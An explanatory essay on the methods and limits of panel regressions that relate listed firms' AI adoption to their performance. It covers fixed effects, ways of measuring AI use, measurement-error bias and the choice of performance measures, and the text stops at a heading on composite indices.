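# Panel regressions of AI adoption on the performance of listed firms: what they can and cannot show about whether AI works

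## What these studies ask and how they are built

Panel regressions of AI adoption look for a statistical link between how much artificial intelligence (AI) a company uses and how well it performs. Most cover listed firms, whose shares trade on a stock exchange and which must therefore publish accounts. Researchers take figures for sales, profit and assets from these accounts, and often use the text of annual reports to score each firm's AI intensity, meaning how much AI it uses. They then estimate how performance varies with this score across hundreds or thousands of firms over a decade or more.

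Many of these studies share a template with three parts. The main regression tests whether AI use goes with better performance. A mediator, such as innovation, is a proposed channel through which AI affects performance. A moderator, such as management quality, is a proposed influence on the size of AI's effect. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The value-creating potential of AI*, studied Chinese listed firms from 2010 to 2022, with the firms' data assets as the mediator and managerial capability as the moderator. *The art of the successful dance* (2026) covers 2,852 Chinese listed firms over the same years, with market power and AI policy as moderators. Jian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The sustainability payoff of AI*, used data from 2011 to 2023 and proposed "green financial innovation" as the channel. All three papers report that AI helps, and Shi and colleagues say their checks establish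 causation.

### The main regression

A panel is a table of data on the same firms over several years, with one row for each firm in each year (a firm-year). A regression fits an equation that predicts one column, here performance, by multiplying other columns by numbers called coefficients and adding the results. The coefficients are usually those that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The coefficient on AI intensity is the difference in predicted performance that goes with one extra unit of AI intensity when the other columns in the equation stay the same.

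Those other columns are the control variables, typically firm size, debt and age. Researchers include them to deal with confounders, which affect both AI use and performance and so produce a misleading association between the two. For example, large firms may use more AI and also be more productive because of their scale. Controlling for size removes that part of the association.

Every coefficient comes with a standard error, an estimate of how far chance alone would typically move it from its true value. By convention, researchers call a coefficient statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. In a panel with tens of thousands of rows, even a tiny coefficient can easily be significant. The rows are not independent, since a firm that does unusually well one year often does well the next. Ignoring this tends to make standard errors too small, so the textbook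 chapter *Causal Panel Designs* requires "clustered" standard errors, which allow for correlation among the rows of one firm.

The baseline equation is:

$$Y_{it} = \beta A_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it} \qquad (1)$$

Here $i$ stands for the firm and $t$ for the year. $Y_{it}$ is the firm's performance, $A_{it}$ its AI intensity, and $X_{it}$ its control variables, with coefficients $\gamma$. The studies aim to estimate $\beta$, the coefficient on AI intensity. The error term $\varepsilon_{it}$ includes everything else that affected the firm's performance that year.

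The remaining two symbols are fixed effects. The firm effect $\mu_i$ is a separate constant for each firm that captures whatever about the firm stays the same throughout the panel, such as its founding history or location. The year effect $\lambda_t$ captures whatever affects all firms alike in a given year, such as a recession. Including firm effects is arithmetically the same as subtracting each firm's own average from its figures before running the regression, which leaves only within-firm variation, meaning each firm's movements around its own average. The subtraction does not remove confounders that change over time, such as a new chief executive who both buys AI and cuts waste. It also does not remove reverse causation, where good results pay for the AI.

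### Two firms, two years

Suppose one firm starts using AI at the beginning of year two and another never does. We measure each firm's performance by its return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of assets.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-adopter | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap between them | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The adopter was 4 percentage points ahead of the other firm before it had any AI, and 4.5 points ahead in year two. Comparing the firms' changes, rather than their year-two levels, therefore gives a difference of 0.5 points.

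Equation (1) can produce both answers, depending on whether it includes firm effects. If $A_{it}$ is 1 for the adopter in year two and 0 in the other three rows, and there are no controls, $\beta$ is 4.5 with year effects alone and 0.5 with both year and firm effects. Both versions are panel regressions on the same four rows, so having several years of data does not by itself mean that an estimate rests on change over time.

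Many studies use industry effects, one constant for each industry, instead of firm effects. If the two firms here are in the same industry, a regression with industry and year effects still gives 4.5, because a constant the two firms share can't remove the gap that already existed between them.

Even the 0.5 depends on the scale used to measure performance. Both firms' returns grew by exactly one eighth, so a researcher who used logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, would find no difference between the adopter's change and the non-adopter's.

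*A tale of two effects* (Certo, Withers and Semadeni, 2017) illustrates the distinction with two questions about research spending. Do firms perform better over time when they invest more in it? Do firms that invest more outperform firms that invest less? The answers often differ. The paper reviews studies in the *Strategic Management Journal* that had run a Hausman test, which checks whether estimates from changes within firms agree with estimates that also use differences between firms. The two sets of estimates differed significantly in 66 per cent of those studies. That difference does not make either set wrong, but a result of one kind cannot be used in place of the other.

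Adding fixed effects can change the sign of an estimate. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, scored large US companies from 1 (no current use of AI) to 5 (AI deeply embedded in the business) for each year from 2016 to 2025. One outcome they studied was Tobin's q, a firm's market value relative to the book value of its assets. Outside the technology sector, the coefficient for level 5 against level 1 on the logarithm of Tobin's q was 0.478 with no fixed effects and −0.232 with firm and year effects. Two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, account for a good part of the negative figure, because weak demand and slower customer growth reduced their valuations just as their AI scores rose. Without them the coefficient is −0.133. Few firms outside technology reached level 5, so one or two companies could change the estimate substantially. Yu and colleagues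 describe all their coefficients as correlations, not effects of AI.

A reader can usually tell which comparison a study makes by checking its tables for the words "firm fixed effects". Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Improving the Interpretation of Fixed Effects Regression Results*, ask authors to word their results so that the comparison is clear. For these studies, that would be something like "as a firm's AI use rises over time, its performance rises".

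### Adding a channel and a condition

To test a mediator, researchers estimate two more equations. Write $M_{it}$ for the mediator, for instance the number of patents the firm applied for that year:

$$M_{it} = a A_{it} + \gamma^{M} X_{it} + \mu^{M}_i + \lambda^{M}_t + \varepsilon^{M}_{it} \qquad (2)$$

$$Y_{it} = c A_{it} + b M_{it} + \gamma^{Y} X_{it} + \mu^{Y}_i + \lambda^{Y}_t + \varepsilon^{Y}_{it} \qquad (3)$$

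The superscripts mark that the controls' coefficients, the fixed effects and the errors can differ between equations. In equation (2), $a$ is the association between AI intensity and the mediator. In equation (3), $b$ is the association between the mediator and performance at a given level of AI intensity, and $c$ is the association between AI intensity and performance at a given level of the mediator. The product $ab$ is the estimated indirect effect, the part of AI's effect that supposedly runs through the mediator. When all the equations use the same rows and controls, $\beta = c + ab$ holds exactly as a matter of arithmetic, whether or not AI actually affects performance through the mediator. Interpreting $ab$ as a causal effect requires, among other things, that no confounder affects both the mediator and performance.

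A moderator, $W_{it}$, enters through a product with AI intensity, the interaction term:

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 A_{it} + \theta W_{it} + \delta (A_{it} \times W_{it}) + \gamma^{W} X_{it} + \mu^{W}_i + \lambda^{W}_t + \varepsilon^{W}_{it} \qquad (4)$$

The association between AI intensity and performance is now $\beta_0 + \delta W_{it}$, so it differs from firm to firm. A positive $\delta$ means the association is stronger where the moderator is higher. The coefficient $\theta$ is the association between the moderator and performance for a firm with no AI. The coefficient $\beta_0$ applies only to a firm whose moderator equals zero, and such a firm may be impossible.

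### One study that follows the whole template

Cao, Hao and colleagues (2025) include every element of this design in *Whether, How and When Do Artificial Intelligence Technologies Improve Enterprise Total Factor Productivity?*, published in the *Journal of Internet Technology*. Their panel has 40,960 firm-years from 4,395 Chinese listed companies between 2003 and 2022. AI intensity is the logarithm of one plus the number of times 73 keywords appear in the annual report, a count that can mismeasure actual use. Performance is total factor productivity, the output that measured labour, capital and other inputs do not account for. The AI coefficient is 0.099 when AI intensity is the only explanatory variable, 0.073 with industry and year effects, and 0.046 with controls added. The mediator is patent applications. Here $a$ is 0.345 and $b$ is 0.030, so the indirect effect is about 0.010, or 22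 per cent of the total effect. The moderator is the average age of directors, supervisors and senior managers, with a $\delta$ of −0.002 that is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

In Cao and colleagues' study, a "unit" of AI is a one-point increase in the logarithm of a word count, which doesn't measure money spent or systems installed. This makes it hard to see how decision-makers could use the 0.046 as a reference point for judging the return on AI investment, which is the use Cao and colleagues propose. A report with two keyword mentions scores about 1.1 units higher than a report with none, which corresponds to about 5 per cent higher productivity. A firm that already has 50 mentions would need nearly 140 to rise one unit.

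The equations contain industry effects but no firm effects, so the estimated effect of AI can include adopters' long-standing advantages, like the 4-point head start in the two-firm example. The controls, which include size, age, debt and state ownership, account for some of these advantages, and the fall from 0.073 to 0.046 shows that the controls matter. They do not include, for example, how well the firm was run before it first mentioned AI.

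### Three claims about whether AI works

People who cite a positive $\beta$ as evidence that "AI works" may mean any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One is that AI models have become more capable, and the evidence for that comes from tests of the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, records that leading models scored above 90 per cent on undergraduate-level examinations and that two companies' models reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A regression on company accounts is poorly suited to detecting such progress, because new models reach many firms at about the same time, and whatever they add to all firms equally goes into the year effect $\lambda_t$, leaving $\beta$ unchanged. Cao and colleagues' data also stop in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November of that year.

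Another claim is that using AI improves the work people apply it to. Researchers can test this by comparing the same kind of work with and without the AI system. Some studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that software developers finished certain tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster with AI assistants. High test scores do not guarantee such gains. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests but less well in real conditions.

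Equation (1) directly addresses only one of the three claims, that firms that use more AI perform better. This claim can be false even if the other two are true. In *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance*, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry found no statistically significant rise in firms' productivity or profit within four years of first adopting AI. The ministry suggests that the full benefits may not appear until firms make complementary investments. It is also possible that the work AI speeds up is a small part of a firm's costs, or that competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers. The claim can also be true for reasons unrelated to AI's usefulness, since profitable firms can afford more AI.

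The phrase "AI capability" makes these claims easier to confuse, because two fields use it differently. In AI research, it means what a model can do, as shown by tests of the model itself. Management researchers use it to describe a company. In *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Capability*, Mikalef, Fjørtoft and Torvatn (2019) define it as a firm's ability to organise its resources and apply AI to business tasks. They include data and computing infrastructure, staff skills, and a culture willing to use AI. *Artificial intelligence capability* (2021) introduced an instrument for measuring this capability and reported that firms with more of it are more creative and perform better.

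Two firms that license the same model on the same day have access to the same model capability, but one may have clean data and trained staff while the other has neither. A finding that "AI capability raises firm performance", in the management sense of capability, is about that difference between firms, and it could be true even in a decade when the models did not improve.

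## Measuring how much AI a firm uses

Equation (1) requires an AI score for every firm in every year. Companies have no standard way of reporting their AI use, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) argues that the available datasets measure different things, such as inventing AI and using it, and so can lead to different conclusions.

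| Measure | What gives a firm a high score | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | A respondent reports that the firm uses AI | How much it uses, and uses the respondent doesn't know about |
| Keyword counts | AI terms appear often in the annual report | Whether the text is about use, a plan or a risk |
| Language-model scoring | The report describes deep use of AI | Use the firm does not describe |
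| Job postings and résumés | The firm hires AI specialists | AI bought ready-made |
| Patents | The firm applies for patents on AI inventions | Use of other companies' AI |
| Spending | The firm pays AI suppliers | Free tools, and AI bundled into other software |
| Usage records | Staff are active on one supplier's system | Every other supplier's system |

### Surveys, hiring, patents and spending

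Estimates of AI adoption differ more than tenfold across recent studies, according to *Firm Data on AI* (2026). In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute a puzzle in the firm-level figures more to survey design than to economics. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites an example from Bick's work in which 7 per cent of US firms say they use AI to produce goods or services, but 17 per cent say they use it in at least one business function.

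The US Census Bureau switched from the narrower wording to the broader one in November 2025. In the last survey with the old question, 10 per cent of firms said yes, 4 percentage points more than a year earlier. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) puts adoption at about 18 per cent by the end of 2025, so most of the jump probably comes from the new wording. Year effects would not fully remove the effect of the new wording from a panel, because only firms that use AI outside production switch from no to yes.

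Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measure AI investment using the job histories of 535 million individuals and 180 million job postings. This suits firms that build their own AI, since they need specialists, but it can miss firms that subscribe to a chatbot and hire nobody for it. Indeed Hiring Lab found that almost 6 per cent of firms had at least one job posting that mentioned AI by the end of 2025, a third of the Census figure. The share was higher, at half, among the 1 per cent of firms with the most postings, partly because a firm with thousands of postings has more chances to mention AI.

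Patents are an even narrower measure, because a firm that uses only purchased AI scores zero. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) measures AI adoption by Chinese listed firms through their and their subsidiaries' patent applications in AI-related classes. Castellacci describes how the accounting firm KPMG applied an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP to its own archive of past projects, after which coding errors fell by half. A patent count would miss this because KPMG trained no model and devised no new method. The choice of measure also affects results. Castellacci cites French research in which the productivity advantage of firms that develop AI remains after controlling for selection, while the advantage of firms that buy it does not.

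Company accounts rarely report AI spending separately. Yu and colleagues point out that most firms treat AI costs as operating expenses (salaries, subscriptions, cloud computing), so little of this spending appears in capital expenditure. Payment data are more direct. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards, publishes the share of its clients in each sector that pay any amount for an AI product.

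Castellacci's more basic objection to all such scores is that a single number for a firm averages over AI systems with different purposes and probably different effects. One firm may have a purchased assistant, a fraud detector it built itself and a research tool. Of the 44 firm-level studies Castellacci reviewed, only four recorded what the AI was for.

### Counting words in annual reports

Researchers can use annual reports to score a firm's AI use in past years as well as the present one. The simplest score is a keyword count, like the one in Cao, Hao and colleagues' productivity study, which uses 73 keywords.

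The meaning of such a count changes over time. Cao, Liu and colleagues searched US annual reports from 2010 to 2023 for a list of terms in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*. Until 2017 the most frequent term was "business intelligence", which can also mean ordinary reporting software. "Artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" overtook it in 2018.

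Much of the growth in text about AI in company filings since ChatGPT's release has had little to do with firms' use of AI. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined filings by large US listed firms in the S&P 500. AI-related passages rose 6.3-fold, from 29 per 100 filings in 2017–2022 to 185 in 2023–2025. Passages about AI the firm was already using rose only 3.3-fold, and their share of all AI passages fell from 26 to 13 per cent. In 2023 alone, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while passages about current use stayed at about 9. Most of the added text was general or unclear, rather than about plans or pilots.

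An extra mention of AI in 2024 is weaker evidence that a firm uses AI than one in 2019. Year effects remove only the average rise in mentions, and some firms increased theirs far more than others.

### Scoring reports with a language model

Language models can classify whether the passage around a keyword describes actual use of AI. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence adoption and corporate ESG performance*, did this for Chinese listed firms from 2009 to 2022. They labelled more than 38,000 sentences by hand as "Applied" (AI already in use), "Planned" or "General Mention", and trained a model on them. On 500 deliberately ambiguous sentences, the model's "Applied" labels were correct more often than those of the comparison models.

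They then lose some of that precision by counting a firm as an adopter in any year when the model finds at least one "Applied" sentence. Suppose a report contains 50 sentences about AI trends and plans, and the model wrongly labels 2 per cent of such sentences as "Applied". If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent. Firms that write more about AI are therefore more likely to be counted as adopters by mistake. More than 80 per cent of Chinese listed firms counted as adopters in 2022 under this rule, which treats a firm with one chatbot the same as a firm that uses AI throughout its business.

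Yu and colleagues use a finer scale. They take each firm's 10-K, the annual report that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and keep only the paragraphs that contain a term from a list of AI keywords. They then give those paragraphs and a five-level rubric to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ask for a single score. This produced 4,463 scores for 510 firms.

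| Score | Rubric, in brief | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of current use; AI may appear as a risk or a future need | Everest: AI rules may raise compliance costs |
| 2 | Exploring AI or building the capacity to use it | Best Buy: trains employees in AI |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes, with no emphasis yet on financial results | Fiserv: AI in customer service and fraud prevention |
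| 4 | AI in production, with explicit expectations of savings or revenue | FedEx: AI to improve operational efficiency |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | Meta: AI across its products and services |

In 2025, 11 per cent of the firms scored 5, 10 per cent scored 4, and 18 per cent scored 1. Some boundaries between scores are debatable. The FedEx paragraph describes driverless vehicles and sorting robots that the company was still testing, so another reader might give it a 3. The prompt also tells GPT-5-mini to return only the number, which makes it hard to see which sentence led to a score. Karasan is stricter and accepts an "operational" label only if at least two of three model runs give it and quote overlapping text as evidence.

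Even so, such models can make many errors, as Karasan found by checking a small one, Qwen2.5-7B, against human labels on 1,000 passages. Of the passages the model labelled as actual use, 80.6 per cent were correct, and it found only 56.6 per cent of the passages that did describe use. These figures are probably optimistic, because Karasan also used the same passages to refine the model's instructions. Karasan could use the human labels to correct the totals for all firms together, but that correction doesn't help a panel regression, which needs the right score for each firm.

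### Checking scores against other evidence

Yu and colleagues reviewed their scores by hand and found them largely in line with common expectations. For example, all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Apple have scored 5 since 2023. This is a weak test, because common expectations about these companies come partly from their own public statements.

Yu and colleagues also averaged the scores by industry. These averages had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of firms in the Census survey that used AI in production, where 1 would mean the two rise together exactly in a straight line. Their correlation with Ramp's payment data was 0.72 in 2023, 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. Yu and colleagues caution that both sources cover a very different population, with many smaller and private businesses.

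These correlations are good evidence that the scores rank industries sensibly, but they do not validate the scores of individual firms. Randomly shuffling the scores among the firms within each industry would leave every industry average unchanged, and therefore also the correlations of 0.76 and 0.87. Yet the scores would no longer contain any information about which firms in an industry use more AI. A regression with firm effects also needs a firm's score to rise when its AI use rises, which comparing industries within one period cannot test.

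Cao, Liu and colleagues compared AI disclosure in annual reports with a benchmark of AI use, firm by firm. In the abstract they describe the benchmark as job postings, but the variable they describe in the paper is the share of employees whose résumés list AI skills. Firms with a higher share were significantly more likely to discuss their AI activities in the annual report, and they conclude that disclosure reflects real engagement. But the link is weak. One extra percentage point of AI-skilled staff raised the probability of disclosure by 0.6 percentage points, and a one-point difference between firms is very large, since the average firm had only 0.1 per cent of such staff. Some of the weakness may come from the benchmark, which misses purchased AI.

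*Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) reports that a text-based AI score for startups correlates highly with their AI patents. That check covers only startups with at least one patent, so it leaves out those that talked about AI but never patented anything.

Another approach is to test whether disclosure predicts results. For *AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations*, Galani, Rotaru and Dumitru (2026) counted AI references in the public reports of 284 of the 300 largest companies by revenue in the Fortune Global 500. The other 16 had no usable reports. The number of references roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. Its correlation was 0.003 with revenue growth, 0.066 with profit growth and −0.017 with employment growth. References to generative AI predicted slightly higher revenue growth a year later, but Galani and colleagues ran many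 tests and warn that this result may be noise.

They read the null results as a sign that AI disclosure is mostly strategic communication. The results are consistent with that, but they would look the same if the counts measured AI use perfectly and AI had no short-term effect on growth. A performance regression alone cannot show whether a null result comes from a poor measure of AI use or from AI not improving performance.

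### Firms that overstate their AI

"AI washing" means claiming more AI than a firm has. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has worsened the problem because a firm can now produce a sophisticated account of its AI at almost the same cost whether or not it has any. Managers can also discuss AI without giving figures. Fortune (2026), citing Goldman Sachs, reported that 70 per cent of S&P 500 management teams discussed AI on their quarterly calls but only 10 per cent quantified its impact on specific uses.

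*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares AI talk with AI investment for about 2,300 Chinese listed firms, quarter by quarter. Talk was high and investment low in 12.4 per cent of the 45,128 firm-quarters. The paper cites a similar US figure of about 10.8 per cent. Both percentages depend on the researchers' cutoffs for high and low, and a firm that rents its AI cheaply may wrongly appear to be exaggerating its use of AI.

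US law forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements in their 10-Ks, which is one reason Yu and colleagues chose these filings. In September 2024 the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, warned companies that their AI claims must match what they can do. Cao, Liu and colleagues cite a suit in which investors alleged that the software company GitLab misled them about its AI capabilities. Legal risk should discourage outright falsehoods, but it does little to discourage vague, enthusiastic statements that are true of nearly any firm and still add to a keyword count.

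### Suppliers' usage records

A supplier's logs record use of its AI directly, so the measure doesn't depend on what firms say about AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and administer centrally. OpenAI employed or paid all five authors. They matched customer accounts to the stock-market tickers of US public companies, partly by hand and partly with a language model, and drew a random sample of the matches. They then assigned each week of activity to the company's financial year. This gave 521 firm-years for 417 companies, with messages, active users and output per employee.

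The adopters' median revenue in 2024 was $2.3 billion, against $210 million for non-adopters, and their median workforce was 2,934, against 424. They also spent far more on research and development. Any simple comparison of the two groups therefore largely compares big firms with small ones.

The records also show that a yes-or-no measure of adoption misses growth in use. Among organisations that had adopted by June 2025, the volume of text ChatGPT generated roughly quadrupled by March 2026, but an adoption indicator would be 1 at both dates.

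Another weakness is that the comparison group may include AI users. Chatterji and colleagues define non-adopters as public companies they could not match to a ChatGPT Enterprise account, but staff at those companies may use ChatGPT through personal accounts. Chatterji and colleagues exclude known customers of OpenAI's other products but can't see customers of its competitors, so they warn that the estimated differences between adopters and non-adopters may be too small. For example, suppose that AI raises performance by 1 unit and that 30 per cent of the "non-adopters" use it as effectively as the adopters do. The non-adopters' average then includes 0.3 units of AI's effect, so the measured difference is only 0.7 units.

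### How random error shrinks the coefficient

This shrinking is an example of attenuation, which affects graded scores too. Write $A^*_{it}$ for a firm's true AI use and $A_{it} = A^*_{it} + u_{it}$ for its score, where the error $u_{it}$ is random, meaning unrelated to true use and to performance. Suppose performance is $Y_{it} = \beta A^*_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$, where $\varepsilon_{it}$ is unrelated to AI use. With no controls, the estimated coefficient is the covariance of score and performance (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of the score. The random error contributes nothing to the covariance, which is $\beta\,\mathrm{var}(A^*)$, but it adds to the variance. So in a large sample

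$$\hat\beta = \beta \, \frac{\mathrm{var}(A^*)}{\mathrm{var}(A^*) + \mathrm{var}(u)} = \beta\lambda \qquad (5)$$

The fraction $\lambda$ is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true differences in AI use. If true use has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, the reliability is 0.8, and a true coefficient of 1 appears as 0.8.

Now let a researcher regress the yearly change in performance on the yearly change in the score. With only two years of data, this gives the same coefficient as including firm and year effects. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a firm's true AI use in one year and the next. The variance of the change in true use is $2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{var}(A^*)$, which is small when use changes slowly. The errors in the two years are independent, so they do not cancel, and the variance of their difference is $2\,\mathrm{var}(u)$. Therefore

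$$\hat\beta_{\Delta} = \beta \, \frac{(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{var}(A^*)}{(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{var}(A^*) + \mathrm{var}(u)} = \beta \, \frac{\lambda(1-\rho)}{1-\lambda\rho} \qquad (6)$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is $0.08/0.28$, or about 0.29. With the same score, a regression in changes therefore underestimates the effect by more than two thirds, compared with a fifth in levels, because subtracting last year's value removes most of the true variation and none of the noise.

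A longer panel helps. With firm effects, ten years of data, and a correlation that falls by the same factor each year (0.9 after one year, 0.81 after two), the coefficient would be about 0.55. Whether the errors are independent from year to year matters even more. Companies often reuse text from last year's report, so a score that is too high one year may be too high the next. If the errors were also correlated at 0.9 from year to year, the estimate in changes would return to 0.80. If each firm's error never changed, firm effects would remove it.

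If a coefficient falls when researchers add firm effects, the firm effects may therefore have removed a confounder or most of the signal. Controls that predict AI use can also remove signal. If they account for 30 per cent of the variance of a score with reliability 0.80, the reliability of the remaining variation is 0.71. This could explain some of the fall in the coefficient from 0.073 to 0.046 in Cao, Hao and colleagues' study.

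Attenuation is also a convenient explanation for awkward results, and equation (5) helps to judge when it is plausible. Shen and colleagues estimate an AI coefficient of 0.033 with firm and year effects. The estimate rises to 1.260 when they use an instrument, a variable that shifts AI use and is assumed to affect the outcome only through AI use. They suggest measurement error as one possible reason. If it were the only reason, equation (5) would imply that less than 3 per cent of the variation in their score within firms reflected actual AI use. Either the score is almost all noise, or much of the difference has another cause, such as a faulty instrument.

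### Error that depends on performance

Random error pulls the coefficient towards zero, so researchers sometimes argue that their estimate is, if anything, too small. That argument fails if firms that are doing well talk more about AI. Suppose the score is $A_{it} = A^*_{it} + \kappa\varepsilon_{it} + u_{it}$, where $\kappa$ is the amount by which the score rises when the firm has a good year for reasons unrelated to AI. Then

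$$\hat\beta = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{var}(A^*) + \kappa\,\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(A^*) + \kappa^2\,\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{var}(u)} \qquad (7)$$

If AI has no effect, so that $\beta = 0$, the estimate can still be positive. With the same variances as before (1 for true use and 0.25 for random error), a variance of 1 for $\varepsilon$, and $\kappa = 0.3$, the estimate is $0.3/1.34$, or 0.22. In year-to-year changes, it is $0.6/0.88$, or 0.68, if good years come independently of one another. Fixed effects make this error worse too, because a firm's talk follows its fortunes from year to year while its true AI use barely changes.

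The design of Yu and colleagues' rubric may expose it to this problem. A firm moves from a score of 3 to 4 partly by stating what it expects AI to do for its finances, and a 5 requires AI to be central to its financial performance. A company can make such claims more easily if its AI project coincides with a good year than with a bad one.

Some evidence also links talk about AI to other kinds of success. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) reports that growth in US public companies' capital and research spending came entirely from the largest firms that were positive about AI. Some of that spending was presumably on AI itself, so the pattern does not prove that these firms overstated their use of AI.

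The bias can go in either direction. Cao, Liu and colleagues found that firms with high market valuations were more likely to discuss AI, even after accounting for their AI-skilled staff. Firms with a low return on assets were more likely to discuss AI as a source of revenue. If these firms talk more about AI without using it more, the same AI score could make AI look too good when the outcome is Tobin's q and too bad when it is return on assets.

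## Choosing the performance measure, and what a composite index hides

The outcome $Y_{it}$ in equation (1) can be any of several performance measures, and the choice can decide the result. Yu and colleagues ran the same regression on several outcomes, with firm and year effects. Outside the technology sector, a firm's net profit margin was 12.6 percentage points higher when AI was deeply embedded in the business than when its filings showed no current use. But Tobin's q was lower, as noted earlier, and revenue per employee had no significant association with AI. A researcher who reported only one of these outcomes could conclude that AI helps, harms or makes no difference.

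### What each measure records

| Measure | Calculation | One way it can rise without useful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | Profit divided by assets | The firm writes down the value of old assets |
| Return on equity | Profit divided by shareholders' equity | The firm borrows to buy back its shares |
| Profit margin | Profit divided by revenue | Suppliers cut their prices |
| Tobin's q | Market value divided by the book or replacement value of assets | Investors become enthusiastic about AI |
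| Revenue per employee | Revenue divided by staff | The firm moves work to contractors |
| Total factor productivity | Output that measured inputs do not account for | The firm raises its prices |

The last row reflects how researchers measure output. Productivity is supposed to be about quantities, but researchers rarely know a listed firm's own prices, so they usually measure output as revenue adjusted for average prices in the industry. If a firm raises its prices 5 per cent more than its competitors do and sells the same quantity, its measured productivity rises by about 5 per cent. The error can also hide a real gain, for example if AI lets a firm make the same goods with 5 per cent fewer inputs, but competition forces it to cut prices by 5 per cent. Its measured productivity then barely changes.

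Layoffs raise revenue per employee immediately if sales hold up. Yu and colleagues count about 30,000 job cuts at Oracle and 16,000 at Amazon in the first quarter of 2026, and report that almost all the companies on their list gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason. Revenue per employee rises whether AI took over the work, the remaining staff work longer hours, or the firm dropped projects that would have earned money later.

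Profit can also come from outside a firm's ordinary business. The net margins in Yu and colleagues' data run from −854 to 439 per cent. A margin above 100 per cent means that profit exceeded revenue, so some of the profit must have come from elsewhere, such as the sale of a subsidiary.

### A failed AI project in the accounts

How firms account for AI spending affects several of these measures. *Value of Internally Generated Intangible Capital* explains that US rules require firms to deduct in-house spending on intangibles from profit in the year they spend the money. Firms record equipment as an asset on the balance sheet and deduct its cost from profit gradually.

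Suppose a firm has $100 million of assets on its books and a market value of $200 million. It earns $10 million a year and pays shareholders the same amount. It then spends $5 million on an AI project that never produces anything. If the money goes on salaries, all of it comes out of that year's profit, but if it goes on servers with a five-year life, only $1 million a year does. The table ignores tax, calculates return on assets using assets at the start of the year, and assumes that market value falls by the wasted $5 million.

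| | Before | Project year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets, salaries | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Return on assets, servers | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| Tobin's q at year end, salaries | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Tobin's q at year end, servers | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.99 |

When the money goes on salaries, even a project that achieves nothing raises both measures, because the lost cash shrinks the assets they divide by. Bendle and Butt (2018), in *The Misuse of Accounting-Based Approximations of Tobin's q*, note more generally that when such a ratio is above 1, as it usually is, even a completely wasted investment raises it.

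The dip and recovery in return on assets also looks like a "J-curve", in which a new technology first hurts performance and later improves it. Yu and colleagues see a J-curve in the margins of firms outside technology, which are 2.7 points lower when AI is in specific products or processes and 12.6 points higher when it is deeply embedded. The end of a spending programme could return margins to their starting point after such a dip, but could not raise them so far above it.

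### Tobin's q and market enthusiasm

The economist James Tobin defined q as the market value of a firm's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them. Bartlett and Partnoy (2018), in *The Misuse of Tobin's Q*, show that researchers in law and finance mostly use a simpler ratio, market value divided by book value. Book values leave out a large part of firms' intangible assets, so firms that rely on software, data or brands tend to have a high q whatever their performance, and these firms may well use more AI too. When Bartlett and Partnoy repeated an influential study of corporate governance with a different version of q, the associations the study had found disappeared.

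Market value also reflects what investors expect. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, scored firms by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. Buying shares in the most exposed firms and shorting the least exposed would have earned 5 per cent in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have made much use of ChatGPT in that time, though investors may have been right about these firms' future.

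An extreme case came on 15 April 2026, when the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become an AI computing business. It had no history in that field, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Its shares rose 582 per cent that day and had fallen about 30 per cent by noon the next day, according to CBS News' *Allbirds says it's ditching footwear and pivoting to become an AI company*.

Enthusiasm for a whole sector is harder to detect. Among technology firms, Yu and colleagues estimate a coefficient of 0.154 for deeply embedded AI on the logarithm of q, with firm and year effects. The coefficient becomes −0.160 when each sector has its own year effects, which remove any rise in valuations that technology firms share. They infer that investors give the whole sector credit for AI.

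### Building a composite index

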